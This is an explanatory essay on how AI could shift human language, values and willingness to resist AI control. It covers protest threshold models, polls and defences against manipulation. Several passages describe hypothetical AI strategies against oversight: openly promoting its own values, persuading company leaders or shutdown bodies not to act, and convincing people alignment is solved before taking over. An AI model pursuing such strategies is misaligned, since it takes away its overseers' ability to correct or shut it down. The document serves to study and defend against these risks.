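Early versions of ChatGPT used some words, such as "delve", unusually often, which let researchers trace its influence on how people speak. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, searched 737,083 hours of podcasts. They kept only episodes that sounded unscripted, because people can't paste a chatbot's words into a spontaneous conversation. To estimate how common "delve" would have been without ChatGPT, they combined usage data for other words that had followed the same trend before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

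Between 13 and 18 months after the release, "delve" appeared in about 44% more science and technology episodes than this estimate predicted. The increase was about 30% in education and business podcasts and 9% in a sample covering all topics. In sports podcasts, the word became slightly less common. Of the 36 words most characteristic of ChatGPT's writing, 28 became more common, though the increase was statistically clear for only 13.

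*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) also found a moderate rise in such words in unscripted speech, but many of them had been becoming more common before 2022, so ChatGPT might only have amplified an existing trend. Yakura and colleagues checked for such a trend by repeating their analysis as if ChatGPT had come out on each of 28 earlier dates, and found no similar rise.

They also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The chatbot used one of two words for the same thing, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, participants described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 3% of participants had noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary.

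By early 2026, however, the use of "delve" had fallen to 15% below the predicted level in science and technology podcasts and 35% below in the general sample. People had learned to recognise the word as a sign of AI writing, and OpenAI's newer models no longer overused it. The researchers suspect that speakers began to avoid it. This looks like the kind of resistance that Jedlička expects. But "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", which attracted less attention, stayed more common than predicted. People seem to resist the influences they recognise, so the unnoticed drift that *Memetic Capture* describes could still happen.

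Chatbots also have unusual influence because millions of people talk to the same few systems. In a simulated social network, Yakura and colleagues found that a speaker with many connections spread its preferred word much further than an equally committed speaker placed at random, and the word reached people who had never talked to that speaker. New models then learn from what people write, so a preference that chatbots spread can come back to them.

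### From words to ideas

Adopting a value is harder than picking up a word, which takes no effort and rarely conflicts with anything else a person cares about. The evidence that AI makes people's ideas more alike is mixed. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* cites studies in which people who wrote with AI wrote more like each other, even when they used models from different companies, and argues that this similarity is more than superficial.

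Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, objects that most such studies don't separate language from ideas. He examined entries to programming contests on Kaggle, where the two are easier to tell apart. The code had become more alike in its wording, but he found no evidence that contestants were solving problems in more similar ways. Some of the measurements may also be unreliable. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) argues that a common measure of similarity responds to text length before it responds to homogenization.

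The evidence closest to values comes from Rahman and colleagues, whose three chatbots all shifted people's priorities towards their own interests. Selection would require a shared bias like this, because it pushes many people in one direction instead of cancelling out. But the shift faded within minutes, so it could change a culture only if people acted on it, wrote it down or encountered it again often enough.

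### An AI that promotes its values openly

*Partial value takeover without world takeover* (Katja Grace, 2024) considers how an AI system could spread its values on purpose, unlike the spread of the word "delve", which OpenAI does not seem to have intended. Grace argues that a system too weak to seize power might do better by promoting its values openly, as a human with unusual tastes might write a blog or make videos. People who worry about misaligned AI often imagine instead that a system would hide its odd values until it could seize power. A system that talks to billions of people every day could also take its values for granted in conversation, or imply that admired people share them.

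Her example is an AI that wants red vertical stripes near the letter X. It could design a flag with that pattern and say the flag stands for something people already like. Gambling on total power may not be worth it for the AI. A 1% chance of controlling the whole future gives it 1% of the future on average, so lasting influence over 2% would be better.

Grace's strategy would be easier to detect than secret scheming, but it could begin much earlier, before AI systems could take over. At worst, she writes, people might lose nearly everything they value before a takeover was close. She isn't sure this would happen, because people might enjoy their new flags and lose nothing.

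The example avoids Christiano's objection that arbitrary goals lose, because the AI attaches its odd goal to an attractive one. But someone can fly the flag without caring about stripes, in which case only their behaviour has changed. Grace limits her claim to superficial values of this kind. A reader of her post pointed out that an AI that wanted people to spend all their time making stripes would be a much bigger problem. Such demands would also be harder to disguise, and a company that noticed them could retrain the system.

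### AI successionism as a test case

If selection can spread acceptance of AI control, an obvious place to look for it is successionism, the view that AI should replace humanity. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports on a private symposium in New York in September 2025 about building a "worthy successor" to humans. Its organiser, the AI market researcher Daniel Faggella, argues that consciousness may be the most precious thing in the universe and that humans may not be the best beings to carry it forward. The attendees included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and think tanks that influence American AI policy. One researcher from a major AI company said he didn't mind if humans died out, because AI systems had learned from human writing and the human spirit would live on in them.

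Some people there disagreed and wanted to merge with AI or improve humans with technology. Effective accelerationism, a movement that began in 2022 and wants to develop AI as fast as possible, also overlaps with successionism. Its founder, Guillaume Verdon, has written that the movement "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", but people who use the label may only want faster progress.

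None of these accounts gives a reliable figure for how many people are successionists. Faggella told one dissenting speaker that this was "probably the only room in the country" where most people disagreed with him. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, quoted in Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, thinks the believers are few but hold very influential positions. *Why I am not a successionist* reports a personal impression that a large fraction of the AI safety community would accept replacement by a sufficiently advanced and aligned AI, which is a milder view than Faggella's.

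Successionism came from people, not AI. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, was already arguing in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT, that digital life was the natural next step in cosmic evolution. As Christiano would predict, successionism consists mostly of older ideas, such as faith in progress and concern for more and more kinds of beings, and its supporters seem to have got it from each other.

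AI systems might help to spread successionism. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Kulveit describes two opposing pressures on chatbot personalities. Where nobody moderates them, the personalities that spread best are those that get people to protect and copy them, often by claiming to be conscious or by talking about a partnership between humans and AI. But companies want their chatbots to seem harmless, and often train them to deny being conscious. Kulveit expects chatbots to pass on softened versions of successionist ideas, but says the overall effect is unclear.

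One piece of evidence fits his account. In the month-long trial described in "Emotional attachment to AI and taking its side", warm chatbots slightly strengthened participants' belief that AI is conscious, a belief successionism draws on. But someone can believe that a machine has feelings and still be far from wanting it to replace humanity.

Some readers of Kulveit's essay rejected its approach. One argued that thoughtful people mostly reach successionism by reasoning about consciousness and the future of value, and that almost any opinion, including concern about AI risk, could be discredited by explaining it as a convenient belief. Kulveit answered that almost no philosophers endorse the forms of successionism he describes, and that people can find profound-sounding reasons for nearly any view on such difficult subjects. To settle this, researchers would need to know what successionists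 believed before they worked on AI or used it heavily, and what changed their minds.

Publicity has also created opposition to successionism. The Vox article calls for a new humanism to compete with it, and several of Kulveit's readers wrote slogans against it, such as "You can't take AI replacement back". One of them worried about having contributed to a war of slogans, and another suspected that AI might be better at producing catchy phrases than at maintaining humane institutions.

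## How many people would have to change, and whether the change could be undone

Slogans and chatbots influence people one at a time, but keeping control of AI takes many people, including voters, officials, engineers and sometimes crowds. Most of them look at what others are doing before they act, so a small change in many individuals can have a large effect on a society or no effect.

### How a protest starts or fails to start

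In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) explained how two nearly identical crowds can behave in opposite ways. He assigned each person a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. Someone with a threshold of 0 will act even if no one else has. Thresholds differ because some people want the outcome more than others do, or have less to lose.

His example was a riot, but the arithmetic is the same for a protest against AI control. If 100 people in a square have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person with a threshold of 0 starts, which brings in the person with a threshold of 1. Those two bring in the person with a threshold of 2, and the protest grows until all 100 have joined. If the person with a threshold of 1 is replaced by someone with a threshold of 2, the first person still starts, but nobody is willing to be second, so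 the protest never grows beyond one person.

The two crowds have 99 people in common. Granovetter imagined newspapers describing one as a crowd of radicals and the other as solid citizens watching a troublemaker, and he warned against guessing people's attitudes from what a crowd does.

A change in values would raise someone's threshold. In the simple model from "Changed values and false reassurance as two routes to acquiescence", a person resists when *p* × *h* is greater than *c*, the cost of resisting. Suppose that resisting alone costs 40 and that each other person who joins lowers the cost by 0.4. Ana's *p* × *h* is 24, so she will join once more than 40 others have. If she came to care slightly less about human self-government and the product fell to 22, she would wait until more than 45 had joined. She would still want to resist, but if enough people wait for a few more others to join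 first, nobody starts.

A protest can also unravel. Suppose all 100 people are in the square and the one who started it goes home for good. The person with a threshold of 99 now sees only 98 others and leaves. The person with a threshold of 98 then sees only 97, and so on until the square is empty. Granovetter called this kind of collapse a reverse bandwagon. If somebody willing to act alone turned up the next day, everyone would come back.

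Real thresholds are unlikely to be so evenly spaced. Granovetter also tried a bell curve of thresholds with an average of 25. With a standard deviation below about 12.2, no more than about six people joined, but just above that figure nearly all 100 did. The table uses his method but keeps the standard deviation at 15 and varies the average. In the table, people are assumed to leave if too few others remain.

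| Average threshold | Protesters if nobody has started | Protesters if all 100 are already there |
|---|---|---|
| 28 | 100 | 100 |
| 30 | 4 | 100 |
| 70 | 0 | 96 |
| 72 | 0 | 0 |

A rise from 28 to 30 is enough to stop a protest from getting going, but a protest that is already under way survives until the average passes about 71. Resistance is therefore much easier to prevent than to stop, and a slow change in values would do the most damage before people had organised. (Apart from Granovetter's own figures, these numbers are invented.)

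Granovetter's paper did not test the model against real events, and it assumed that people follow their thresholds exactly. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) gave simulated people a small chance of acting too early or failing to act when their threshold was reached. One missing person then mattered much less, and in groups where nobody was willing to go first, somebody sometimes did so by chance. These effects were stronger in larger groups, so a whole country's resistance is probably less fragile than that of 100 people in a square, and also harder to suppress.

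### Silence that hides opposition

The revolutions of 1989 in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone, including the people who took part. The economist Timur Kuran argued in *Now out of Never* (1991) that the surprise came because so many people had been hiding what they thought. He distinguishes the private preference someone would express without social pressure from the public preference they convey. Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification* explains that "preference falsification" means choosing a public preference that differs from the private one.

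By hiding their dislike of their governments, East Europeans misled one another about the chances of a successful uprising and made the governments look invincible. Once enough people lost their fear, opposition could grow very quickly. Kuran told the political scientist Yascha Mounk that people dislike falsifying their preferences and that doing so burdens them, which helps to explain why they can stop so suddenly.

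A quiet public might therefore want human control as much as ever. An AI system might keep people quiet without changing their values, by making each opponent feel alone. For example, an assistant might tell everyone who asked about a march that hardly anyone was going, and its prediction would come true if they all stayed at home as a result.

But Kuran's explanation is easier to apply after a revolution than before one. Silence looks the same whether people are afraid, falsely reassured or really content, and if their values had changed, they would have no hidden opposition to express. A secret vote would help to tell these cases apart.

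### Winning over a few people

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that the public may not need to change at all. An AI system could start with the leaders of the company that built it, who probably expect AI to turn out well and, like anyone, are biased in favour of things they helped to create. Such a company already supplies software to much of the economy and talks to a large part of the public. The post cites dictators as evidence that a few determined people can take over a state. It answers the objection that dictators were just lucky by arguing that Lenin failed for years until a war gave him an opportunity, and that an AI could wait for one too.

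The post grew out of a conversation with a friend who saw power as something like an efficient market. The friend argued that when someone finds a new way to gain power, others notice and adapt, so a society can't be hacked suddenly, as a computer can. One commenter added that if AI made everybody more persuasive, more people would compete for power, and power might be spread more evenly. The post acknowledges that most would-be dictators fail.

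Powerful people also disagree about AI. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that even leaders of the companies building the most advanced systems are calling for a slowdown, while President Trump opposes one because he fears it would give China an advantage. An AI that won over one side would still have to deal with the other.

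How much protection such divisions offer depends on the rules. Suppose five separate bodies, such as a court and a regulator, have a say in whether to shut down an AI system, and the system has a 50% chance of persuading each one not to. If any one of them can order a shutdown, the system has to persuade all five, and its chance of doing so is about 3%. If all five must agree to a shutdown, it needs to persuade only one, and its chance is about 97%. These figures assume the bodies decide independently. If they all relied on the same AI adviser, the 3% could rise to nearly 50%.

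AI could influence leaders without persuading them. In another online discussion, one participant expected officials to trust AI advisers because the advisers had so often been right and useful, and because they would summarise much of what the officials read. A critic replied that the temptation to defer to a competent adviser is a different problem from persuasion, and that democracies have survived human technical advisers who weren't very trustworthy. The first participant answered that leaders with human advisers still did nearly all the important thinking themselves, including judging whether the advice was true.

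An AI could gain control by winning over a few leaders, without changing many people's values and perhaps without changing anyone's. An official who defers to an AI may value human control as much as before, and might stop deferring if the AI made a serious mistake. The same is true in a scenario that a reader suggested in a comment on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, in which a persuasive AI still needs humans to run the economy. It would convince everyone that the alignment problem was solved, speed up the introduction of robots and then take over. In both cases people would be acting on false beliefs.

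### American opinion in 2026

There are many recent US polls on AI, and most show negative views. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares surveys by Pew, Gallup, Quinnipiac, Annenberg and Ipsos, all of which chose participants at random. The table gives results from four of them.

| Survey in 2026 | Negative answer | Positive answer |
|---|---|---|
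| Pew, June | More concerned than excited: 52% | More excited than concerned: 9% |
| Gallup, May | More harm than good: 39% | More good than harm: 9% |
| Quinnipiac, March | More harm than good: 55% | More good than harm: 34% |
| Ipsos, October | Extremely bad for society: 17% | Extremely good for society: 2% |

Part of the variation comes from the wording. Pew and Gallup offered a middle answer, which 37% and 52% of people chose.

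Many Americans also want AI companies to slow down. In September 2026, 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast and only 8% too slowly, according to *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026). Among Democrats, 76% thought it was too fast, as did 54% of Republicans. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, with little difference between the parties. Only about half said the same of promoting innovation.

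Support for regulation is also high. In another September poll, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies (Quinnipiac University Poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that 77% of voters thought it extremely or very urgent for the government to address the issue.

Fewer people want to stop AI. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that just under two-thirds would support an immediate pause until developers proved advanced AI was safe. However, the institute campaigns on the dangers of AI and commissioned the survey.

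People can hold these opinions without being ready to do much about them. Quinnipiac found that 73% were somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival. But *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction and only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. Some of the 27% may not have meant their answer very seriously, and others may think they can't do anything about the risk. In Granovetter's terms, many Americans could be opponents of AI with high thresholds. Publishing the polls might lower those thresholds by showing people how many others agree with them.

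### Opposition while use has grown

If using AI made people more willing to accept it, concern should have fallen as use spread. The next table combines figures from Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) and *Americans and AI 2026*.

| Year | More concerned than excited about AI | Use or have used ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 52% | 18% |
| 2024 | 51% | 23% |
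| 2025 | 50% | 34% |
| 2026 | 52% | 44% |

AI use more than doubled (although the question changed slightly in 2026), while concern about AI stayed level. Concern had risen sharply before that, from 38% in 2022, and it is still rising among adults under 30.

Other measures have moved more. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose back to 39%. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that the share who had used a major AI tool rose from 50% in late 2024 to 72% in summer 2026, while the share who were angry about AI rose from 19% to 30%. Overall, opposition has not clearly grown since 2023, but it has persisted even though many more people now use AI.

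People who use AI every day don't seem much less worried about it than other people. In the Rutgers survey, 48% of daily users were worried about AI, compared with half of all adults. Daily users made up 27% of the sample, so about 51% of the other respondents must have been worried. A gap that small could be due to chance, and the other respondents included occasional users as well as people who never use AI. The survey also recruited participants online without random selection.

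Familiarity has not made people want AI in charge either. In the same survey, fewer than one in ten people would let AI make the final decision on matters such as hiring, loans or parole. But people can keep using a technology they dislike. An Ipsos poll quoted in RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?* found that 63% of Americans felt nervous about AI products, and the same share expected to use AI tools more in future.

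These results count against the idea that ordinary use quickly wins people over, but they can't rule out a slower effect. If taking up ChatGPT made people 10 percentage points less likely to be concerned, the 26-point rise in use since 2023 would have lowered the national figure by only 2.6 points. Bad news about AI, such as job losses, could easily have hidden a drop that small. Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026.

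The polls also measure attitudes and beliefs, which can shift easily, rather than values. In the Rutgers survey, about 46% of Americans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest in both 2024 and 2026, but confidence fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans. The presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican in between, which is a more likely explanation than a change in either group's values.

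The question about keeping AI under human control comes closest to measuring a value, and a large majority, eight in ten, favored human control. To find out whether the value itself is weakening, pollsters would have to keep asking that question for years, and also ask whether people would still want human control if AI governed well.

### Whether people would want to change back

Step 5 of the argument is that people whose values had changed would not want to change them back. In his exchange with Kokotajlo about persuasion tools, Christiano gave this as a reason to treat such changes as potentially irreversible.

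Christiano also considered the reply that a change today may hardly matter if values keep drifting towards whatever spreads best, since later drift will overwrite it. He was not very persuaded. He thought it fairly likely that people or AI systems would eventually try to shape the future deliberately, and that the drift might then stop, in which case the values common at that time could last indefinitely. But he accepted that this might take so long that today's changes would have disappeared by then.

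People can change back without wanting to. Few religious people plan to lose their faith, yet some do. Suppose that every year 5% of those who accept AI control stop accepting it, for whatever reason, and 10% of everyone else start. Acceptance will settle at two-thirds of the population. If the influence behind that 10% then ended, acceptance would halve in about 14 years. It would be permanent only if hardly anyone ever drifted away from it or if the influence never stopped. (These numbers are invented too.)

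AI also influences some people more than others. About half of American adults still don't use chatbots, and those who do differ in how much they listen to them. People who kept their old values could argue with the rest, vote against them and perhaps start a protest. But in Granovetter's model of crowds, a protest by five people who still care will grow only if someone else is willing to join a protest of that size.

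A new generation could undo the change, because children don't automatically adopt their parents' values. This is less likely if AI also plays a large part in raising them (see "Children raised with AI companions").

People also have values about their own values. Someone might welcome AI control and also believe that nobody should manipulate another person into wanting something. If they found out that an AI system had deliberately made them welcome its control, they might doubt their contentment, much as someone might rethink a friendship after learning that the friend was paid. So people whose values had been changed might want to change back. But they would have to find out what had happened and still dislike manipulation. If their values had changed as a side effect of ordinary products, there might be no manipulator to be angry with.

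AI systems with conflicting aims might help to reverse a change in people's values. If one system had persuaded people to accept its control, a rival could gain by exposing what it had done. The rival would have more reason to win people's support for itself than to restore their earlier values, although competition might at least keep people aware that they had a choice. If all the leading systems benefited from people accepting AI control, none would have a motive to change that.

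### When a loss of will would be final

Even a temporary loss of the will to resist AI could have permanent effects. Suppose most people stopped caring about human control for twenty years. During that time, the last engineers who could run the power grid without AI might retire, and governments might hand their armed forces over to systems that nobody could switch off. If people then began to care again, they would no longer be able to take back control.

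A loss of will is a point of no return if it lasts longer than people's ability to act. Suppose the will to resist disappears in 2040 and would return in 2060. If people lose the means to regain control in 2050, then 2040 was the point of no return, because after that date nobody who could have acted wanted to. If they keep the means until 2070, they have from 2060 to 2070 to regain control. People in 2040 could not be sure which case they were in.

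A change in values, like false reassurance, would therefore need to last only until people had lost the means to resist. The argument about values then rests on a weaker assumption, but it also differs less from the argument about false reassurance.

The number of people who would have to change also depends on who has the power to restore human control. If a whole electorate could still vote to restore it, an AI system would have to influence millions of people for years. If only a few dozen officials and engineers could shut the system down, it might be enough for them to lose the will to do so. That could happen without any change in national polls, which survey the general public.

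## Proposals for protecting human judgment

If control of AI could depend on a few dozen officials being willing to use an off-switch, their judgment needs as much protection as the switch. Measures to protect people's judgment from manipulation are called cognitive security, by analogy with computer security. The term is most common in military writing, but *Behavioral Outcomes of Human Cognitive Security within an Integrative Modeling Framework* (2026) quotes a broader definition, "the state of having trusted boundaries protecting cognitive assets" against unauthorised influence.

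The word "unauthorised" fits computers better than people. A computer's owner can list who may log in, but people rarely decide in advance which arguments may change their minds, and they would learn little if they did.

Defences can act on the person, the channel that carries messages, the AI system or the law. In an early survey, *Artificial Influence*, Burtell and Woodside (2023) considered a ban on persuasive AI, clear identification of AI systems, truthful AI and legal remedies, and concluded that none would give complete protection. Since then, researchers have tested several defences on people talking to AI, and the European Union has turned some proposals into law.

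### Labels and warnings

A label saying that a message comes from AI is easy to add and easy to understand, but Burtell and Woodside suspected that it would not stop people from being persuaded. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,601 Americans. Everyone read an AI-written message about a little-known policy question, such as whether colleges should pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, some were told that a human expert had, and the rest were told nothing about who wrote it.

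The messages raised support by 9.7 points on average. Almost 95% of the people who saw the AI label believed it, yet the shift in their opinions was within about a tenth of a point of the shift among people who saw no label. Earlier results were mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which people found arguments less persuasive when the label named an AI instead of a human. The later study called the AI an "expert", which may have offset some of that distrust.

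A label can show people who wrote a message, but not why. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a short warning that AI models can be instructed to persuade and may present only one side. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, a model argued against participants' views on housing or other political questions. Those who had seen the warning changed their views about 48% less than those who had not. Telling people which way the AI would argue made no detectable difference, and the warning did not significantly reduce their trust in AI generally.

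Even if a warning also halved the 12.9-point shift that Hackenburg and colleagues measured in Britain, the AI would still be about as persuasive as the professional canvassers were without a warning.

Warnings were less effective in a shopping experiment. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) secretly marked a random fifth of an e-book catalogue as sponsored and had 2,012 people choose a book. Of those using an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books first, 22.4% chose one, compared with 61.2% of those using a chatbot told to promote them. When the researchers warned people about the promotion and put a "Sponsored" label on each promoted book, 55.5% still chose one, which was not a significant reduction.

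The difference may be due to the shoppers having nothing to defend. The sponsored books were no worse than the others, whereas someone with a political opinion has a reason to resist a machine that argues against it. If so, warnings protect the opinions people already have and do less for someone who has never thought about the question.

### Learning the techniques in advance

Inoculation is modelled on vaccination. People see a weakened example of a manipulative technique, such as scapegoating or a false choice between two options, and learn how it works, so that they can recognise it later. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) cites a meta-analysis in which the resistance extended to arguments the training had not covered. It also describes a field experiment that played 90-second training videos before other videos for about 5.4 million YouTube users.

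But people who recognise a manipulative technique may still misjudge whether a claim is true. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) cites five studies in which training helped people spot emotional manipulation, but helped them tell true from false only when the training came with a reminder to think about accuracy.

Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, built a training on persuasive strategies from 214,646 claims that fact-checkers had examined in 51 languages. They sorted the strategies into 13 groups, such as appeals to fear and borrowed authority. Some of their 749 American participants learned about these groups and were reminded that persuasive language doesn't make a claim false. All participants then rated how believable they found 20 claims, including false ones that AI had written,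 on a scale from 1 to 7.

The researchers measured how much more people believed the true claims than the false ones. Training widened this gap by 0.23 points overall, which could have been chance. The gain was 0.42 points for unfamiliar claims and almost nothing for familiar ones.

Inoculation has a more basic weakness against current AI, which seems to persuade mainly by supplying a lot of information. A person trained to notice tricks may have none to notice in a long list of relevant claims, even if the list leaves out everything on the other side.

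### Assistants that watch the conversation

People could also have a second AI watch the first one. Poonsiriwong and colleagues built a monitor that appears as an animated dog and barks when it detects manipulation. They tested it on 150 people who planned a trip and prepared a work presentation with a chatbot. Ten of the chatbot's 28 messages were meant to contain a manipulative pattern, such as flattery or favouring a brand. The table shows how often people chose what the chatbot was steering them towards.

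| Protection | Choices that followed the steer |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% |
| Briefing and a writing exercise | 59.3% |
| Live warnings that people could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Live warnings that required a written reply | 63.0% |

With only 30 people in each group, just the dismissible warnings made a statistically significant difference. Half of the unprotected participants chose a more expensive, lower-rated hotel, compared with 13% of those who got these warnings. People who got the warnings were no more likely to say afterwards that the chatbot had been manipulative, so they seem to have resisted the manipulation without becoming more aware of it.

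*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* reports an even larger effect. In the study, 488 people asked for advice from an AI with a hidden harmful aim, such as steering them towards risky investments. For some participants, the interface tagged each manipulative reply and let them see which phrase was manipulative and the motive behind it. Their beliefs moved 78% less towards the AI's goal than those of the other participants.

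However, this interface could read the manipulative AI's plan, which named the tactic it was about to use, whereas a real monitor would have only the conversation. When two of the researchers labelled 100 replies from the text alone, they agreed with each other only moderately, and an AI classifier hardly agreed with them. The 78% therefore measures how well people can resist when the alerts are correct, and nobody yet knows how to build a monitor that reliable.

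False alarms would be a bigger problem in everyday use than in experiments. In the group with dismissible warnings, the dog caught about 87% of the planned manipulations and barked at about 23% of the other messages. Suppose that only one message in 50 is manipulative. Out of 1,000 messages, the dog would bark correctly at 17 and wrongly at about 220, so roughly one warning in 14 would be right. People would soon stop paying attention. (The one in 50 is invented.)

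A stronger version of the assistant would filter messages or answer them on the user's behalf. It might also help just by staying unconvinced. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (Sasaki, 2025) added a second AI to a conversation as a fellow listener. People changed their attitudes more when this AI agreed with the persuader, and less when it continued to disagree.

### Who checks the filter

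Sasaki's result also shows how a filter could do harm, since a manipulator who swayed the assistant would also sway its user. Whoever controls a filter also chooses what its user never sees, and so has more influence than any single persuader. The company that sells the filter may also sell the chatbot it screens.

An independent monitor would help with the last of these problems. Poonsiriwong and colleagues chose a model that anyone can download, so that an outside group could run the monitor and people could eventually run it on their own devices. But a separate monitor can still miss the same things as the system it checks, because inputs that fool one AI model often fool others.

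A filter can also be too suspicious. Guo and colleagues taught their list of persuasive strategies to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and asked it to judge claims it had no information about. When they left out the reminder that persuasion doesn't imply falsehood, the model became worse at telling true claims from false ones, because it started treating true claims as suspect. Including the reminder made it much better at this than it had been with no training.

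Auditors could test filters by sending them honest and manipulative messages from every political side and publishing the error rates. They would first have to agree on which messages were manipulative, and the two researchers who labelled the 100 replies often couldn't. The audit would then depend on the same human judgment that the filter was supposed to protect.

### Debate and slower conversation

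In AI debate, two systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, in the hope that each will expose the other's errors. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested this by having judges answer questions about stories that only the debaters could read. The judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one.

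Those questions had correct answers, and the debaters could quote the story to prove them. A debate about how much human self-government matters has no such text to settle it. Both debaters are also AI systems, so if the question is whether AI should have more control, they might have the same interest in the result. Kokotajlo mentions debate as a possible defence against persuasion tools but isn't confident that it will work.

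Another option would be to limit the length and speed of a chatbot's replies. This is only an inference from the experiment in which short, slow replies removed the AI's lead over coached debaters, and nobody has tested it as a defence. The limit would still leave the AI as persuasive as an expert human, and it would make the chatbot less useful for other tasks. An AI could also make up for shorter replies by returning to the subject more often.

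### Dai's long-run defences

Dai doubted that any of this would be enough in the long run. In a reply to Kokotajlo about persuasion tools, he could think of only two lasting defences.

One proposal is to build AI that can tell sound arguments from merely persuasive ones and filter out the merely persuasive ones, both for people and for itself. Nobody knows how to do this, and it would require progress in metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how it can reach correct answers. Even if someone succeeded, most people would have to accept the filter's judgments without being able to check them.

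The other defence is to withdraw into a circle of trusted people and AI systems and block everything else. This needs no breakthrough, but any errors the members share would go unchallenged. If many groups did this, they could no longer settle their disagreements with each other by talking.

Kokotajlo mostly agreed about the long run but thought there were more immediate problems to survive first. He was also hopeful that technology, which had already helped people reason together through Wikipedia and searchable records of old conversations, would do so in ways nobody had thought of yet.

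Dai's *Three AI Safety Related Ideas* proposed a more technical plan. An AI would take its final goals from what people would conclude in a safe, familiar virtual world where nobody could manipulate them. At first the AI couldn't simulate such a world, so it would learn from real people instead. If those people were later corrupted, a sufficiently powerful AI could stop relying on them and work out the goals for itself.

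However, such an AI would stop listening to its users once it decided that their values had gone wrong. If it were mistaken, they would have no way to correct it. Dai recognised this conflict between keeping AI open to correction and protecting it from corrupted humans. Such a plan might preserve people's values by giving up the control those values were supposed to protect.

### What AI companies have promised

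In the first version of its plan for severe risks, OpenAI tracked persuasion as one of four dangerous capabilities, alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and AI acting on its own. It removed persuasion from the second version, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), and said it would instead deal with persuasion through its rules for how models behave, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

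The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that tracking persuasion had been one of the best things about the first version, and that other companies' plans lacked it. Fortune (2025) quoted another critic who called the change a mistake, but also an AI safety researcher outside OpenAI who found it reasonable, partly because persuasion is hard to test before a model is released.

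The subject appears again in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with EU rules and a California law. The framework lists "harmful manipulation" as a severe risk. It describes three levels of capability for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and prefers to monitor for it after release. Monitoring could catch a government using ChatGPT for propaganda, but it would be less likely to catch ChatGPT gradually changing its users' values unless somebody measured those values.

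Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, with severe harm as a likely result. The company would then need a detailed safety argument to justify releasing the model. The threshold, also labelled exploratory, concerns people misusing a model. Google DeepMind recommends fairly modest protection against theft of such a model because the harm would come slowly and society could defend itself. But if people's values were changing, they might be least likely to notice harm that came slowly.

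Google DeepMind has also published the most extensive tests of manipulation by AI. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) reports nine studies with more than 10,000 people in Britain, the United States and India. Researchers told an AI to manipulate participants' choices about investments or dietary supplements, then measured whether it succeeded and how often it used manipulative tactics. The AI was least effective on health, and success on one subject did not predict success on another. A model that passes a test about investments could therefore still be good at manipulating people's political views. The company is still working out how to test ethically whether AI can manipulate deeply held personal beliefs.

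Anthropic set no threshold for persuasion in the October 2024 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, saying the capability was not yet well enough understood. The company relies more on rules for the model's character. The constitution it published for Claude in 2026 tells the model not to manipulate people, and treats any influence it would be uncomfortable disclosing as a warning sign. This is a sensible test for deliberate manipulation, but it would not have flagged the chatbots that briefly shifted people's priorities in Rahman and colleagues' experiment, because they took no side and so had nothing to disclose.

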